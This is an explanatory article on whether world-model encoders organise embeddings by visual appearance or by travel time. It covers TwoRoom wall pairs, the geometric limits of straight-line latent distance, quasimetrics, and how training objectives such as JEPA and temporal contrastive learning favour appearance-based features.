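# Visual shortcuts in learned representations: testing whether a model follows appearance or dynamics

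## What is a visual shortcut in a learned representation?

A neural network that works with images usually starts by turning each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The part of the network that does this is the encoder, and the space of all possible embeddings is the latent space. Many systems compare two situations by the distance between their embeddings. A visual shortcut is present when that distance reflects how similar two situations look, even though the task depends on how quickly one can lead to the other.

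Appearance and dynamics usually agree. A robot arm that has moved for a tenth of a second looks much as it did before, and an arm that looks very different has usually been moving for a while. A model can therefore pass many tests using appearance alone. The two disagree only where the environment's rules block a short path or open a quick route between distant places.

### A dot in two rooms

Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, built a small simulated arena that researchers now call TwoRoom. It shows two rooms from above, in a picture 64 pixels wide and 64 high, with a wall between them and one door in the wall. Neither the wall nor the door ever moves. The agent is a dot. An action is a displacement of at most 2.45 pixels, and at each step the dot moves by that amount. It has no momentum, and if an action would carry it through the wall, it stops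 where it hits. These rules are the dynamics of the arena: they fix which state follows from a given state and action, and chance plays no part. Getting from the bottom left corner to the bottom right takes around 90 steps. (Later studies draw the same layout in a larger picture, so distances in pixels do not carry over from one study to another.)

As You, Tao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, a TwoRoom picture depends only on the dot's position. The wall is in the same place in every picture, so two pictures look alike when the dot is in nearly the same place in both. Comparing them pixel by pixel is cruder than comparing the dot's positions, because once the two dots no longer overlap, the number of differing pixels is the same whether they are ten pixels apart or fifty.

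The temporal distance between two states is the smallest number of steps that leads from one to the other. Recordings usually contain the logged time gap instead, which is the number of steps the agent took, and an agent that wanders takes more than it needs. The gap is still a fair guide to temporal distance in TwoRoom. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the gap with the length of the shortest open path and found a rank correlation of 0.883, where 1 would mean that both put all pairs in the same order. The correlation was 0.779 for pairs whose path runs through the door.

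*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder that turns each picture into an embedding of 192 numbers. The latent distance between two pictures is the straight-line distance between their embeddings, calculated as it would be for two points on a map but with 192 coordinates. This formula has no term for walls, doors or actions, so latent distance reflects the wall only if the encoder places the embeddings so that it does.

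An encoder turns one moment into an embedding, and a predictor takes that embedding and an action and forecasts the next embedding. Together they form a world model. LeWorldModel is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), so it learns to predict embeddings rather than pixels. Its TwoRoom training data are 10,000 recorded trips averaging 92 steps, in which a simple, noisy program steered the dot to the door and then to a target in the other room. The model learns from the pictures and actions, without scores or distances. Good prediction does not guarantee a useful distance between embeddings. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, notes more generally that a latent state can support accurate forecasts and still fail to arrange states by which can be reached from which.

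### Planning towards a picture of the goal

A planner is a procedure that uses the world model to choose actions. The user sets the task with a picture of the desired outcome, say the dot in the far corner. The encoder turns both the current picture and the goal picture into embeddings. The planner then proposes a sequence of actions, and the predictor works out, one step after another, the embedding that this sequence should lead to. The cost of the sequence is the squared latent distance between that final predicted embedding and the embedding of the goal:

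$$C = \lVert \hat{z}_H - z_g \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{z}_H$ is the predicted embedding after $H$ steps and $z_g$ is the embedding of the goal picture. Squaring the distance does not change which sequence has the lowest value. Sobal and colleagues use a variant that adds up the distance at every predicted step. The planner carries out all or part of the best sequence, takes a new picture and plans again.

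Two common ways to search for a good action sequence are gradient descent and the cross-entropy method. Gradient descent starts from one sequence and repeatedly adjusts every action in the direction that lowers the cost, which it finds by differentiating through the predictor. The cross-entropy method draws many random sequences, keeps those with the lowest cost, and draws the next batch from a distribution fitted to them. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* and found that the cross-entropy method succeeded more often overall but took much longer. LeWorldModel uses the cross-entropy method to plan 25 environment steps ahead, drawing 300 sequences per round and keeping 30.

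Both searches assume that a state whose embedding is nearer the goal's embedding is also nearer the goal in the arena. You et al. checked this in TwoRoom by placing the dot at every open position on a grid and measuring the latent distance to a goal. They give figures for one goal. Within 12 pixels of it along the shortest path, latent distance put positions in almost the right order (rank correlation 0.91). Over the whole arena the correlation was −0.17, so positions with smaller latent distances tended slightly to be farther from the goal.

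The effect on a planner is easiest to see at a wall. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, used a general-purpose pretrained image encoder in DotWall, an arena much like TwoRoom. Planning with plain latent distance reached 21 of 25 goals in the same room as the start and 6 of 25 in the opposite room. They attribute this gap to how far ahead the planner looks. To reach the doorway, the ball may first have to move in a direction that increases the latent distance to the goal. If the predicted sequence ends before that distance falls again, the correct first moves score worse than moves that achieve nothing. Li and colleagues show a TwoRoom run that fails this way, with the dot stopped near the wall.

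Counts like 21 against 6 are hard to interpret, though, because a goal in the other room is usually also a longer trip, and long trips are hard for other reasons. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) matched same-room and cross-wall cases in TwoRoom on distance, and registered the test in advance. The success rate was 39.1 percentage points higher for same-room goals. The difference fell to 12.7 points with a different scaling of the actions, and with another trained copy of the model, the rate was 6.4 points lower for same-room goals. A planner's success rates on either side of a wall are therefore weak evidence about whether its distance follows appearance or dynamics. Comparing the distances themselves is a more direct test.

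### Shortcut learning

The word "shortcut" comes from research on image classifiers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on the standard test, which uses new examples from the same source as the training data, but fails when the conditions change.

In one toy example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on a standard test, where new pictures keep this arrangement. When the shapes appear in other places, it does no better than guessing, because it had learned to use location. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the standard test, since the moons are smaller. Because shape, size and location all give the right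 answer on that test, it is impossible to tell from the score which one the network uses. The same problem occurs with photographs. A classifier trained on photographs in which cows mostly stand on grass may fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

Much the same idea applies when a model outputs a distance between two states instead of a label. The intended rule is temporal distance, and the shortcut is visual similarity. The standard test draws its pairs from the same kind of recordings that the model trained on. In the usual TwoRoom evaluation, for instance, the goal image comes from 25 steps after the starting state in the same recording.

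The analogy is imperfect because the star-and-moon network was trained on the task it later failed, while a world model is trained to predict embeddings. That training need not make latent distance correspond to anything in particular. The planner's designer chooses to treat the distance as a measure of progress. A plan may therefore fail because the encoder left out information, or because the distance is a poor measure of the information it kept.

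Geirhos and colleagues also describe testing for shortcuts with examples in which the cues disagree. One of their pictures shows a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. Standard networks classify it as an elephant, which is better evidence of the rule they use than their answers on thousands of ordinary cat pictures, where shape and texture both indicate a cat.

### Four kinds of pair

For distances, the equivalent of the elephant-skinned cat is a pair of states whose temporal distance doesn't match how different they look. In the 64-pixel TwoRoom, the dot needs three steps to move between two positions six pixels apart on open floor. If the wall separates those positions and the door is thirty pixels away, the route is about sixty pixels long and takes at least 25 steps, but the two pictures still differ only by a dot shifted six pixels. The opposite case, in which two states look far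 apart but are few steps apart, requires a change in the environment's rules. For example, two positions sixty pixels apart on open floor are normally at least 25 steps apart, but a teleporter between them could reduce that to one step.

| Pair of states | Example | Distance, if it follows appearance | Distance, if it follows the dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks near, is near | Neighbouring positions on open floor | Small | Small |
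| Looks far, is far | Opposite corners of the arena | Large | Large |
| Looks near, is far | Two sides of a wall, away from the door | Small | Large |
| Looks far, is near | Two ends of a teleporter | Large | Small |

Both rules give the same answer in the top two rows, so no number of such pairs can show which rule a model follows. Wall pairs and teleporter pairs can, because a distance based on appearance is too short across a wall and too long across a teleporter.

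TwoRoom supplies the wall pairs, and *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) uses it to test planning where closeness in space and closeness in time differ. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) used a reproduction of LeWorldModel to compare pairs of positions in the same room with pairs on opposite sides of the wall, grouping the pairs by straight-line distance. On average, squared latent distance was 4% smaller across the wall. Singh also trained a small additional network to estimate the number of steps between two embeddings, using only logged time gaps, and its estimates were 24% larger across the wall. In this one trained model, then, latent distance did not reflect the wall, which shows that it was not following the dynamics. This does not show that it was following appearance, since a distance unaffected by the wall could depend on something else.

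Pairs of this kind are scarce among positions that are close together, where they would be most useful. Among Singh's pairs that were 20 to 40 units apart, about a quarter lay across the wall, and some of those must have been close to the door, where the detour is short. Between 80 and 100 units, about two thirds lay across it, but those positions look far apart anyway, so both rules give a large distance. The recordings can make useful pairs even rarer. In the data that Sobal and colleagues generated, only around 35% of trajectories pass through the door. The rest stay in one room, where the straight line is also the shortest route. A trajectory contains a clear wall pair only if it visits both sides of the wall at nearly the same height, well away from the door.

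Teleporter pairs never occur in TwoRoom because step length is limited. The dot moves at most 2.45 pixels per step, so it needs at least 13 steps to end up 30 pixels away, and two states that look far apart are always some way apart in time. More data from the same arena would not produce teleporter pairs. Producing them requires changing the dynamics, as Wang and colleagues did in Teleported-PointMaze, a maze where touching the right-hand wall moves the agent to the left-hand side.

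## Why can latent distance not simply equal travel time?

If latent distance followed the dynamics perfectly, it would be proportional to temporal distance for every pair of states. In most environments no encoder can achieve this, because straight-line distance has mathematical properties that travel time lacks. Even with a model that predicted its environment without error, the two distances would differ somewhat.

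### Shortest, average and recorded time

*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* defines the temporal distance from a state $s$ to a goal $g$ as

$$d^*(s,g) = \min\{T : \text{some sequence of } T \text{ actions leads from } s \text{ to } g\}$$

and sets it to infinity if no sequence leads there. One can picture every state as a point, with an arrow to each state that a single action can reach. The temporal distance is then the number of arrows on the shortest route. Since arrows have a direction, the distance from $s$ to $g$ and the distance from $g$ to $s$ are separate numbers.

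This definition assumes that an action always has the same result. *Learning the Minimum Action Distance* (Steccanella, Evans and colleagues, 2025) extends it to environments with chance by counting any transition with a nonzero probability as one step. This gives a lower bound on travel time, which can be very loose. If a jump across a gap has a 1% chance of success and otherwise leaves the agent where it was, the minimum action distance across the gap is 1, but crossing takes 100 attempts on average.

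Average travel time depends on the policy, the rule by which an agent picks its actions. In a corridor of ten cells, numbered 0 to 9, an agent can step left or right, and it stays put if it steps into either end. Cells 2 and 5 are three steps apart, so an agent that heads straight for its target needs three steps in either direction. An agent that chooses left or right by coin toss needs 24 steps on average to get from cell 2 to cell 5, and 36 to get back, because the corridor extends farther beyond cell 5 than beyond cell 2.

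A logged time gap is the number of steps in a single trip. Suppose the agent starts in cell 2, walks right to cell 9, returns to cell 0, bumps into the end once, walks to cell 9 again and comes back as far as cell 5. The recording then shows a gap of 7 + 9 + 1 + 9 + 4 = 30 steps between two states that are three steps apart. Steccanella and colleagues note that a logged gap is an upper bound on the minimum action distance, because the agent made the trip in that many steps. Two states that never occur in the same recording have no logged gap at all.

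A latent distance that matched average times or logged gaps exactly would therefore still differ from temporal distance.

### A corridor with a one-way jump

Suppose one rule of the corridor changes, so that stepping right from cell 9 lands the agent in cell 0. Stepping left from cell 0 still does nothing. Getting from cell 8 to cell 1 now takes three steps, through cells 9 and 0, but getting from cell 1 to cell 8 takes seven because the jump doesn't work in reverse. In the image, the two cells are seven apart in both directions.

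Straight-line distance is the same in both directions, but the trip from 8 to 1 takes 3 steps and the trip from 1 to 8 takes 7. No single number can match both. Adding coordinates to the embedding does not help, because the distance is still symmetric. Ten of the corridor's 45 pairs have this problem, and the worst is 9 and 0, which are one step apart in one direction and nine in the other.

A planner could manage without the exact numbers if the distance at least put states in the right order for every goal. No symmetric distance can do that in this corridor either. Write $L(a,b)$ for the latent distance between cells $a$ and $b$:

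- Cell 0 is one step from cell 9 and four from cell 4, so $L(0,9)$ must be smaller than $L(0,4)$.
- Cell 4 is four steps from cell 0 and five from cell 9, so $L(0,4)$ must be smaller than $L(4,9)$.
- Cell 9 is five steps from cell 4 and nine from cell 0, so $L(4,9)$ must be smaller than $L(0,9)$.

Together these would make $L(0,9)$ smaller than itself.

Travel is often easier in one direction than the other. *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Projective Quasimetric Planning* (Kobanda, Radji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cliff, which is simple to descend and hard to climb. If there is no way back up, the distance down is finite and the distance up is infinite. In TwoRoom the dot can retrace any path, so direction cannot explain a mismatch between latent distance and travel time there.

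### A loop of four states

Straight-line distance can also fail where the agent can undo every move. Suppose four states A, B, C and D form a loop, each one step from its two neighbours. A and C are then two steps apart, and so are B and D. Suppose also that an encoder gives these states embeddings whose straight-line distances equal the step counts.

B is then 1 from A and 1 from C, while A and C are 2 apart. Any path from A to C through a point off the segment between them is longer than 2, so B must be at the segment's midpoint. The same reasoning puts D at that midpoint, so B and D have the same embedding and a distance of 0, when they should be 2 apart. The proof holds in any number of dimensions, including LeWorldModel's 192. The best possible arrangement is a square with sides of 1 and diagonals of about 1.41.

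Ostrovskii (2011), in *Different forms of metric characterizations of classes of Banach spaces*, uses this midpoint argument to find every case where an exact match is possible. With finitely many connected states and reversible moves, the states must either form one unbranched line or all be one step from each other. An exact match is therefore impossible in any real maze with a loop or a T-junction. It is also impossible on an empty floor where the agent moves up, down, left or right, since any two-by-two block of cells is a loop of four.

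Wu, Fan and Zhang (2026), in *Order-Consistent Latent Geometry for Reliable Short-Horizon Planning in World Models*, prove that if latent distance exactly equals travel time, the embeddings along every shortest route must lie on a straight line. A corridor with corners can meet this condition, but only if its embeddings lie on a straight line even though the picture shows a bent corridor.

An exact match between latent distance and travel time is impossible in TwoRoom for the same reason as in the T-junction, for which Linial gives a short proof in *Finite Metric Spaces*. The proof applies here if we treat the door as a single point and measure travel time by path length. Suppose two positions in the left room are equally far from the door, one above it and one below. Their routes to a third position, in the right room, both pass through the door, and an exact match would make both routes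 straight in the latent space. The two left-hand positions would then lie on the same line from the third position, at the same distance beyond the door, so they would have the same embedding although they are in different places.

### Quasimetrics

A quasimetric is a distance that need not be the same in both directions. In the definition that Wang and Isola (2022), in *On the Learning and Learnability of Quasimetrics*, use, its values run from zero to infinity and it satisfies two conditions for all states $x$, $y$ and $z$:

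$$d(x,y) = 0 \text{ exactly when } x = y, \qquad d(x,z) \le d(x,y) + d(y,z)$$

Temporal distance always meets both conditions. Staying put takes no steps, and the shortest trip from $x$ to $z$ cannot be longer than a trip that goes through $y$. Wang and Isola show that the average travel time under a fixed policy is also a quasimetric if the next state depends only on the current one. Straight-line distance is a quasimetric too, but it is symmetric.

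Quasimetrics can represent one-way travel, and they can also represent loops and junctions exactly. Steccanella and colleagues use a simple formula that averages the largest and the mean positive difference between the coordinates of two embeddings, with adjustable weights. With all the weight on the largest difference, it becomes

$$d(x,y) = \max_i \, \max(0,\; x_i - y_i)$$

Ten numbers per cell are enough to match the corridor's travel times exactly if each cell's embedding lists the steps from that cell to each of the ten cells. The distance from one cell to another is then the largest difference found by subtracting the destination's list from the starting cell's list, entry by entry. For the trip from 8 to 1, the entry for cell 1 gives 3 − 0 = 3, and the triangle inequality guarantees that no other entry gives more. For the trip from 1 to 8, the entry for cell 8 gives 7 − 0 = 7. The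 same method works for the loop of four states, and for any finite set of states that can all reach one another. Straight-line distance could not match the corridor's travel times exactly, however many numbers each embedding contained.

Environments with infinitely many states need an approximation. Kobanda and colleagues cite a theorem that interval quasimetric embeddings, a family of formulas, can approximate any continuous quasimetric on a compact space as closely as desired. A compact space is roughly one that is bounded and includes its edges.

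Wang and Isola compared ways of modelling distance on a toy space of three points, training on eight of the nine ordered pairs and repeating the experiment 100 times. A deep encoder with straight-line distance had a mean squared error of about 59 on the training pairs, against 0.02 for a quasimetric embedding. An ordinary network that predicted a number from two points also reached 0.02, but its predictions for the ninth pair often broke the triangle inequality. The straight-line version could not fit even the distances it was trained on, so its large error came from its distance formula.

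Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023) base a training method for goal-reaching agents on quasimetrics. *Learning Commute-Time-Preserving World Models for Planning* (2026) instead keeps straight-line distance but changes its target to the average time a randomly moving agent takes to go somewhere and come back.

### How much of the mismatch is unavoidable?

Mathematicians measure the misfit by its distortion. Divide each latent distance by the true distance, and then divide the largest of these ratios by the smallest. A distortion of 1 means an exact match apart from units. The loop of four states has a distortion of at least √2, or about 1.41. For a loop with any even number $n$ of states, the smallest possible value is

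$$\frac{n}{2}\sin\frac{\pi}{n}$$

which a regular polygon achieves, as *$\ell^p$-distortion and $p$-spectral gap of finite regular graphs* (2011) shows. This is 1.55 for ten states and never exceeds 1.58, however long the loop. A junction of three one-step arms does better, at 1.15. *Least-distortion Euclidean embeddings of distance-regular graphs* (2026) extends such exact results to a whole family of highly regular networks. More tangled environments can be worse, though for mazes that one can draw on paper without crossing lines, the bound that Linial reports grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of states.

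In TwoRoom the error need not be large. We can again treat the door as a point and give each position four coordinates. The first two are the position's horizontal and vertical offsets from the door if it is in the left room, and zero otherwise. The last two do the same for the right room. Within each room, latent distance then equals route length. For two positions in different rooms, at distances $a$ and $b$ from the door, the route length is $a + b$ and the latent distance is $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$, which is at least about 71% of the route length. The earlier pair of positions, six pixels apart across the wall with a route of about sixty pixels, has a latent distance of about 42.

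Even the best possible encoder would have some mismatch between latent and temporal distance, so a mismatch alone is not evidence of a visual shortcut. The use of straight lines could explain a latent distance of 42 where the route is 60, but a latent distance close to 6 would need another explanation. So would the rank correlation of −0.17 that You and colleagues measured over the whole arena. In the four-coordinate layout, any position more than 1.41 times as far from the goal as another also has the larger latent distance, so the geometry does not force a negative correlation.

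Geometry does not explain why a planner gets stuck at the wall, either. Wu and colleagues show that a planner does not need an exact match. It only needs the agent's latent distance to any later point on a shortest route never to increase as the agent moves along that route. At a junction, this holds when the two branches of the route meet at a right angle or wider. If the angle is sharper, backing away from the junction just before reaching it reduces the latent distance to the goal.

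A test of this used six branches meeting at one point and a planner that knew the outcome of every move. When the branches formed a flat star, 60 degrees apart, the planner reached 60% of its goals by looking one small step ahead and 79.6% by looking six times as far. When the branches pointed both ways along three perpendicular axes, it reached every goal at both distances. Adding a third coordinate to the flat star without changing the directions of the branches made no difference. An embedding of 192 numbers has room for 384 branches pointing both ways along perpendicular axes. In the four-coordinate layout of TwoRoom, the two rooms meet at a right angle, so even a planner that looked one step ahead would find its way to the door.

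Training does not guarantee such a layout, however. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* proves that perfect prediction does not determine the distances. If a world model predicts every next embedding exactly, we can stretch its latent space in one direction and adjust the predictor to match. Every prediction remains exact, but the distances change. If two goals do not lie along the same line from the current state's embedding, the choice of stretch can determine which goal is nearer.

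## Why do training objectives produce embeddings organised by appearance?

A training objective is the rule for calculating the loss, the number that training adjusts a network to reduce. Common objectives for image encoders reward the network for reconstructing an image, predicting an embedding or picking out states that belong together. An encoder can often do these tasks well from appearance alone. The objectives do not use temporal distance, because recordings do not contain it.

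### Redrawing the picture

One long-established method adds a decoder, a second network that redraws the picture from its embedding. The loss is the squared difference between the original and redrawn pictures, summed over all pixels.

A white agent of 4 by 4 pixels on a black picture of 64 by 64 covers 16 of 4,096 pixels, or 0.4%. Each pixel the agent moves sideways adds 8 to the number of pixels that differ from the original picture, until the old and new positions no longer overlap after four pixels. The difference then stays at 32 pixels however far the agent moves. At TwoRoom's top speed, the difference reaches this maximum in two steps, though crossing the arena takes around 90. Pixel difference is therefore a poor measure of physical distance, and even more so of the length of a detour.

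Tracking the agent also reduces the loss only slightly. Leaving the agent out of the redrawn picture adds 16 to the loss, while drawing it four or more pixels from its true position adds 32. If brighter lighting raises every pixel by 0.1, failing to redraw that change adds about 41. An encoder with limited room can therefore reduce the loss more by recording the lighting than the agent's position. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022), an earlier paper by Sobal and others, mentions this weakness under the name "object-vanishing".

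Embeddings can still retain the agent, though. That paper tested several objectives on videos of a single moving dot with noise in the background. It checked what the embeddings contained using a probe, a simple model fitted to read a quantity such as position from them. Reconstruction preserved the dot's position in every setting where the noise was at most 1.5 times as strong as the dot.

An embedding that encodes the exact position may still have the wrong distances, because a flexible decoder can adjust to a stretched latent space, just as a predictor can. The embedding also doesn't have to contain TwoRoom's wall, because the decoder can learn to draw it in the same place each time.

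### Encoders trained on still images

Some world models use a pretrained encoder and keep it frozen, so training changes only the predictor. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) notes that DINO-WM does this with DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder. DINOv2 was trained on still images, without any transitions, in which an action turns one state into another, so it had no examples from which to learn how long anything takes.

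Suppose the door in TwoRoom moves but the images stay the same. Many travel times change, but a frozen encoder still produces the same embeddings, so the latent distances don't change. The predictor can learn the new dynamics from new recordings, but the usual planning cost still uses the old latent distances to compare the predicted embedding with the goal. This explains how a planner with a pretrained encoder could do well within one room of DotWall and poorly across its wall, even with a good predictor.

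### Predicting the next embedding

A JEPA trains its encoder on recordings, so it does see transitions. Its loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda R(z)$$

The first part is the error in predicting the next embedding. An encoder could make this error zero by giving every picture the same embedding, a failure known as collapse. The second part, a regulariser with weight $\lambda$, prevents collapse by penalising embeddings that do not spread out enough.

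The loss still has an easy solution if something in the picture stays constant during a recording but differs between recordings. In the 2022 dot experiments, the noise either changed at every frame or stayed fixed for all 17 frames of a video. Suppose the encoder ignores the dot and copies some of the fixed noise pixels into the embedding. The next embedding then equals the current one, and a predictor that returns its input makes no error. The embeddings are also spread out because each video has different noise, and their coordinates are uncorrelated because the noise pixels are independent. The whole loss, including the regulariser, is therefore zero.

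The trained models behaved as this argument suggests. The probe found the dot when the noise changed but failed when the noise was fixed, even after a million training videos and separate tuning for each noise level. Reconstruction did better with fixed noise because it had to redraw the dot.

*H-JEPA* (2026) points out that the argument shows only that an encoder that ignores the dot can reach zero loss, not that training favours it. The argument also assumes Gaussian noise and a predictor that returns its input. The appendix to *H-JEPA* gives stronger results on all three points. It also notes that a clock or fan that moves predictably is as easy to forecast as a still background, so movement alone does not set the agent apart. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) finds the same zero-error solution under the kind of regulariser that LeWorldModel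 uses, which pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian distribution. When a model predicts an embedding for each patch of the picture, the many static patches also outweigh the few that move, much as 4,080 background pixels outweigh 16 agent pixels.

In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) trained LeWorldModel on a simple version of Pong with a fast ball, two bats that the agent controls and a slowly changing score. They measured the probe's error on a scale where 1 means no better than always guessing the average. With default settings, the errors were 0.003 for the score, 0.999 for the ball and 1.002 for the bats. In an untrained network, they were 0.115, 0.143 and 0.093. Training had therefore removed information about the ball and bats that was available at the start, and the training loss did not show this. Tuning the settings helped a lot in Pong but very little in a golf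 game with more moving parts.

Karmann and colleagues also put a wood texture behind TwoRoom, with a different piece of the texture for each recording. LeWorldModel then reached 28.8% of goals 25 steps away. Variants with an added objective that rewards information about change, by predicting either the action between two frames or an embedding of their difference, reached 99.6% to 100%. A background feature is least useful to a planner when the start and goal pictures share it, because it then adds nothing to the distance between them.

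The ball's disappearance from the embedding is surprising, because Pong has six state variables and the embedding has 192 numbers. *Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) offers an explanation. It proves that, under idealised training, the regulariser fixes how much information the embedding holds, and the prediction error then favours the set of features whose current values together reveal most about their next values. The fine details of a constant pattern can be predicted perfectly from their current values, and there may always be more of them to fill the remaining room. How much a feature changes between frames depends on the time between them, so a model that predicts further ahead may keep different features.

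This account concerns sets of features, so an unpredictable feature can stay in the embedding if it helps to predict others. Levy and colleagues tested this with pairs of pictures and a light that could be either of two colours. At each step, one picture changed and the light took a random colour, so nothing could predict it. The more often the light determined which picture would change next, the more accurately a probe could read its colour from the embedding. They suggest that giving the predictor actions should likewise favour whatever the agent affects, but they have not tested this with real actions. In Pong, LeWorldModel received the actions and its embedding still left out the bats, so supplying actions is not always enough.

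Only the dot's position varies in the usual TwoRoom, so the encoder can't use background features to spread the embeddings out and has to keep the position. Position and action are also enough to predict the next position, because the predictor can store the wall's location in its weights. No part of the loss specifically pushes apart the embeddings of two positions on opposite sides of the wall. Networks tend to give similar pictures similar embeddings unless training separates them, so the embeddings can stay organised by appearance.

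### Recognising states from the same recording

Temporal contrastive learning uses time more directly. It takes a state $s_i$ and a later state $g_i$ from the same recording, and trains the encoder so that a similarity score $f$ picks out $g_i$ from a list of candidates:

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \frac{e^{f(s_i, g_i)}}{\sum_j e^{f(s_i, g_j)}}$$

Two embeddings get a higher score when they are closer together or point in more similar directions. The wrong candidates, called negatives, usually come from other recordings. States that are close in time should therefore have similar embeddings, which seems to be what a planner needs.

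*Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning* (Ziarko, Bortkiewicz et al., 2025) shows how contrastive training goes wrong in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes to targets in a maze. Each recording has its own wall layout, which never changes during play. An encoder can therefore pick out the candidate from the same recording by matching the walls, without learning anything about how far the player has got. With 512 candidates from 512 mazes, guessing at random gives a loss of ln 512, or about 6.2, while matching the walls can bring it close to zero.

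In their experiments, the standard method reached almost perfect accuracy at this matching task very early in training, but its latent distances correlated weakly with the number of steps between states. In a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, each maze formed its own tight cluster.

CRTR puts more than one pair of states from each recording in the batch, so some negatives come from the same maze as the correct answer. With two pairs per recording, a model that only matches the walls can narrow the list to two candidates but cannot choose between them, so its loss cannot fall below ln 2, or about 0.69. Only information that changes during the recording can reduce the loss further. This change takes a few lines of code and does not require anyone to specify which parts of the picture are constant.

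The theory behind it considers an ideal version in which all candidates share the same constant context $C$, such as the walls. Write $X$ for a state, $X_+$ for a later one, and $I$ for mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. If each state fully reveals its context, then

$$I(X; X_+ \mid C) = I(X; X_+) - I(X_+; C)$$

The ordinary objective rewards the first term on the right. The ideal version subtracts the information that the later state gives about the maze. A good embedding may still need to represent the walls, since they determine how long a route is. The subtraction removes the reward for using the walls to identify the maze, but an encoder can still lower the loss by using them to work out which states are close in time.

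Ziarko and colleagues tested CRTR on five puzzles: Sokoban on 12-by-12 boards with four boxes; Rubik's Cube; the sliding-tile 15-puzzle; Lights Out, where pressing a light also switches its neighbours; and Digit Jumper, where the number on each square gives the length of the next jump. The inputs were compact descriptions of the boards rather than camera images, so the results concern surface features in general. They compared CRTR with ordinary contrastive learning, a network that predicts the number of steps between two states, and DeepCubeA, an established puzzle-solving method. Each evaluation used 1,000 puzzles and a search that always explored the most promising state next.

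CRTR was among the best methods on all five puzzles and clearly the best on two. The gains were largest in Sokoban and Digit Jumper, whose boards have a layout that stays constant throughout a game, as the explanation predicts. Rubik's Cube has no constant part, but each move leaves much of the cube unchanged. Simply counting the differing stickers can identify states from the same recording about 90% of the time in its more scrambled part. There the improvement was smaller:

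| Test | CRTR | Ordinary contrastive learning | Predicting step counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubik's Cube with search, solved within 6,000 explored states | 63% | 54% | 0% |
| Rubik's Cube without search, average moves | 448.7 | 1,830.3 | No solutions |
| 15-puzzle without search, average moves | 82.4 | 119.5 | 1,054.3 |

Without search, the program moved to the neighbouring state whose embedding was closest to the goal's. With CRTR, this solved every cube within 6,000 moves, though the solutions were very long, as no cube needs more than 26. Sokoban remained difficult without search, probably because a wrong push can make a puzzle impossible to finish.

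Using two pairs from each recording helped in every puzzle tested, but larger numbers often made results worse, and so did taking all negatives from the same recording. In recordings of a simulated robot hand, CRTR raised the rank correlation between latent distance and time remaining from 0.5–0.8 to above 0.9. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) uses the same sampling method to help agents explore, and reports gains in a maze and in a task where an arm picks objects from a bin.

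### Easy features and reliable features

Matching walls solves the contrastive task almost perfectly, so networks unsurprisingly learn to do it. Networks can also rely on a less effective feature if it is easier to extract than a more effective one.

*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) trained a small network to classify lists of 32 ones and zeros. The first half of each list contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer could read. The second half contained a hard one, an exclusive-or, which depends on whether two values differ and requires a deeper network. The hard feature matched the correct label 90% of the time. When the easy feature matched it 80% of the time, the network relied mainly on the easy one, which made it less accurate. In separate experiments with images, where two features indicated the label equally well, networks relied more on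 colour than shape, and more on shape than texture. The features ranked in the same order by how easily a probe could read them from an untrained network.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two influences on which features a network uses. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it. In one experiment, a standard image classifier could use the colour of a circle or a square to predict the label. The square was more reliable, but when the circle took up four times as much of the picture, the classifier relied on the circle more than its reliability justified. Linear networks had little or no such bias, while adding layers to nonlinear networks increased it. In photographs of birds, reducing the visible area of the background made classifiers better at recognising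 birds in unusual surroundings.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) suggests that the two influences are hard to separate completely. It finds that a shortcut's measured availability rises as its correlation with the true label increases. The measure can also miss a shortcut if the network learns another one first.

All these networks learned from labels, so the findings apply most directly to models that learn to estimate the time between two states, and explain less about JEPAs. In Karmann and colleagues' untrained network, the bats were slightly easier to read than the score, yet training kept the score and lost the bats. If ease of extraction had determined what the network kept, it would have kept the bats, so the objective's bias towards slow features better explains this result.

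### Shortcuts in a model trained on time

A model that learns to estimate time gaps in TwoRoom can use an easy feature, the distance between the dots in the two pictures. This distance is enough on open floor. To account for the wall, the model must also work out whether the dots are in different rooms, which is true when exactly one of them is on the left. This is an exclusive-or, like Hermann and Lampinen's hard feature. It improves the estimate only for pairs on opposite sides of the wall, and recordings that stay in one room contain no such pairs. Nobody has shown that reliance on distance is why any particular model underestimates detours, but the conditions that favoured the easy feature in Hermann and Lampinen's experiment are present in TwoRoom.

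Negatives from the same recording do not solve this problem if the states that look most alike are also usually the closest in time. They also leave a shortcut through features that change gradually. CRTR removes the advantage of features that stay constant during a recording, but a shadow moving across the floor changes. Two frames with nearly the same shadow are close in time, whatever the agent was doing. An encoder that tracks the shadow could match states well, and even score highly when researchers compare its distances with logged time gaps, without containing any information about routes.

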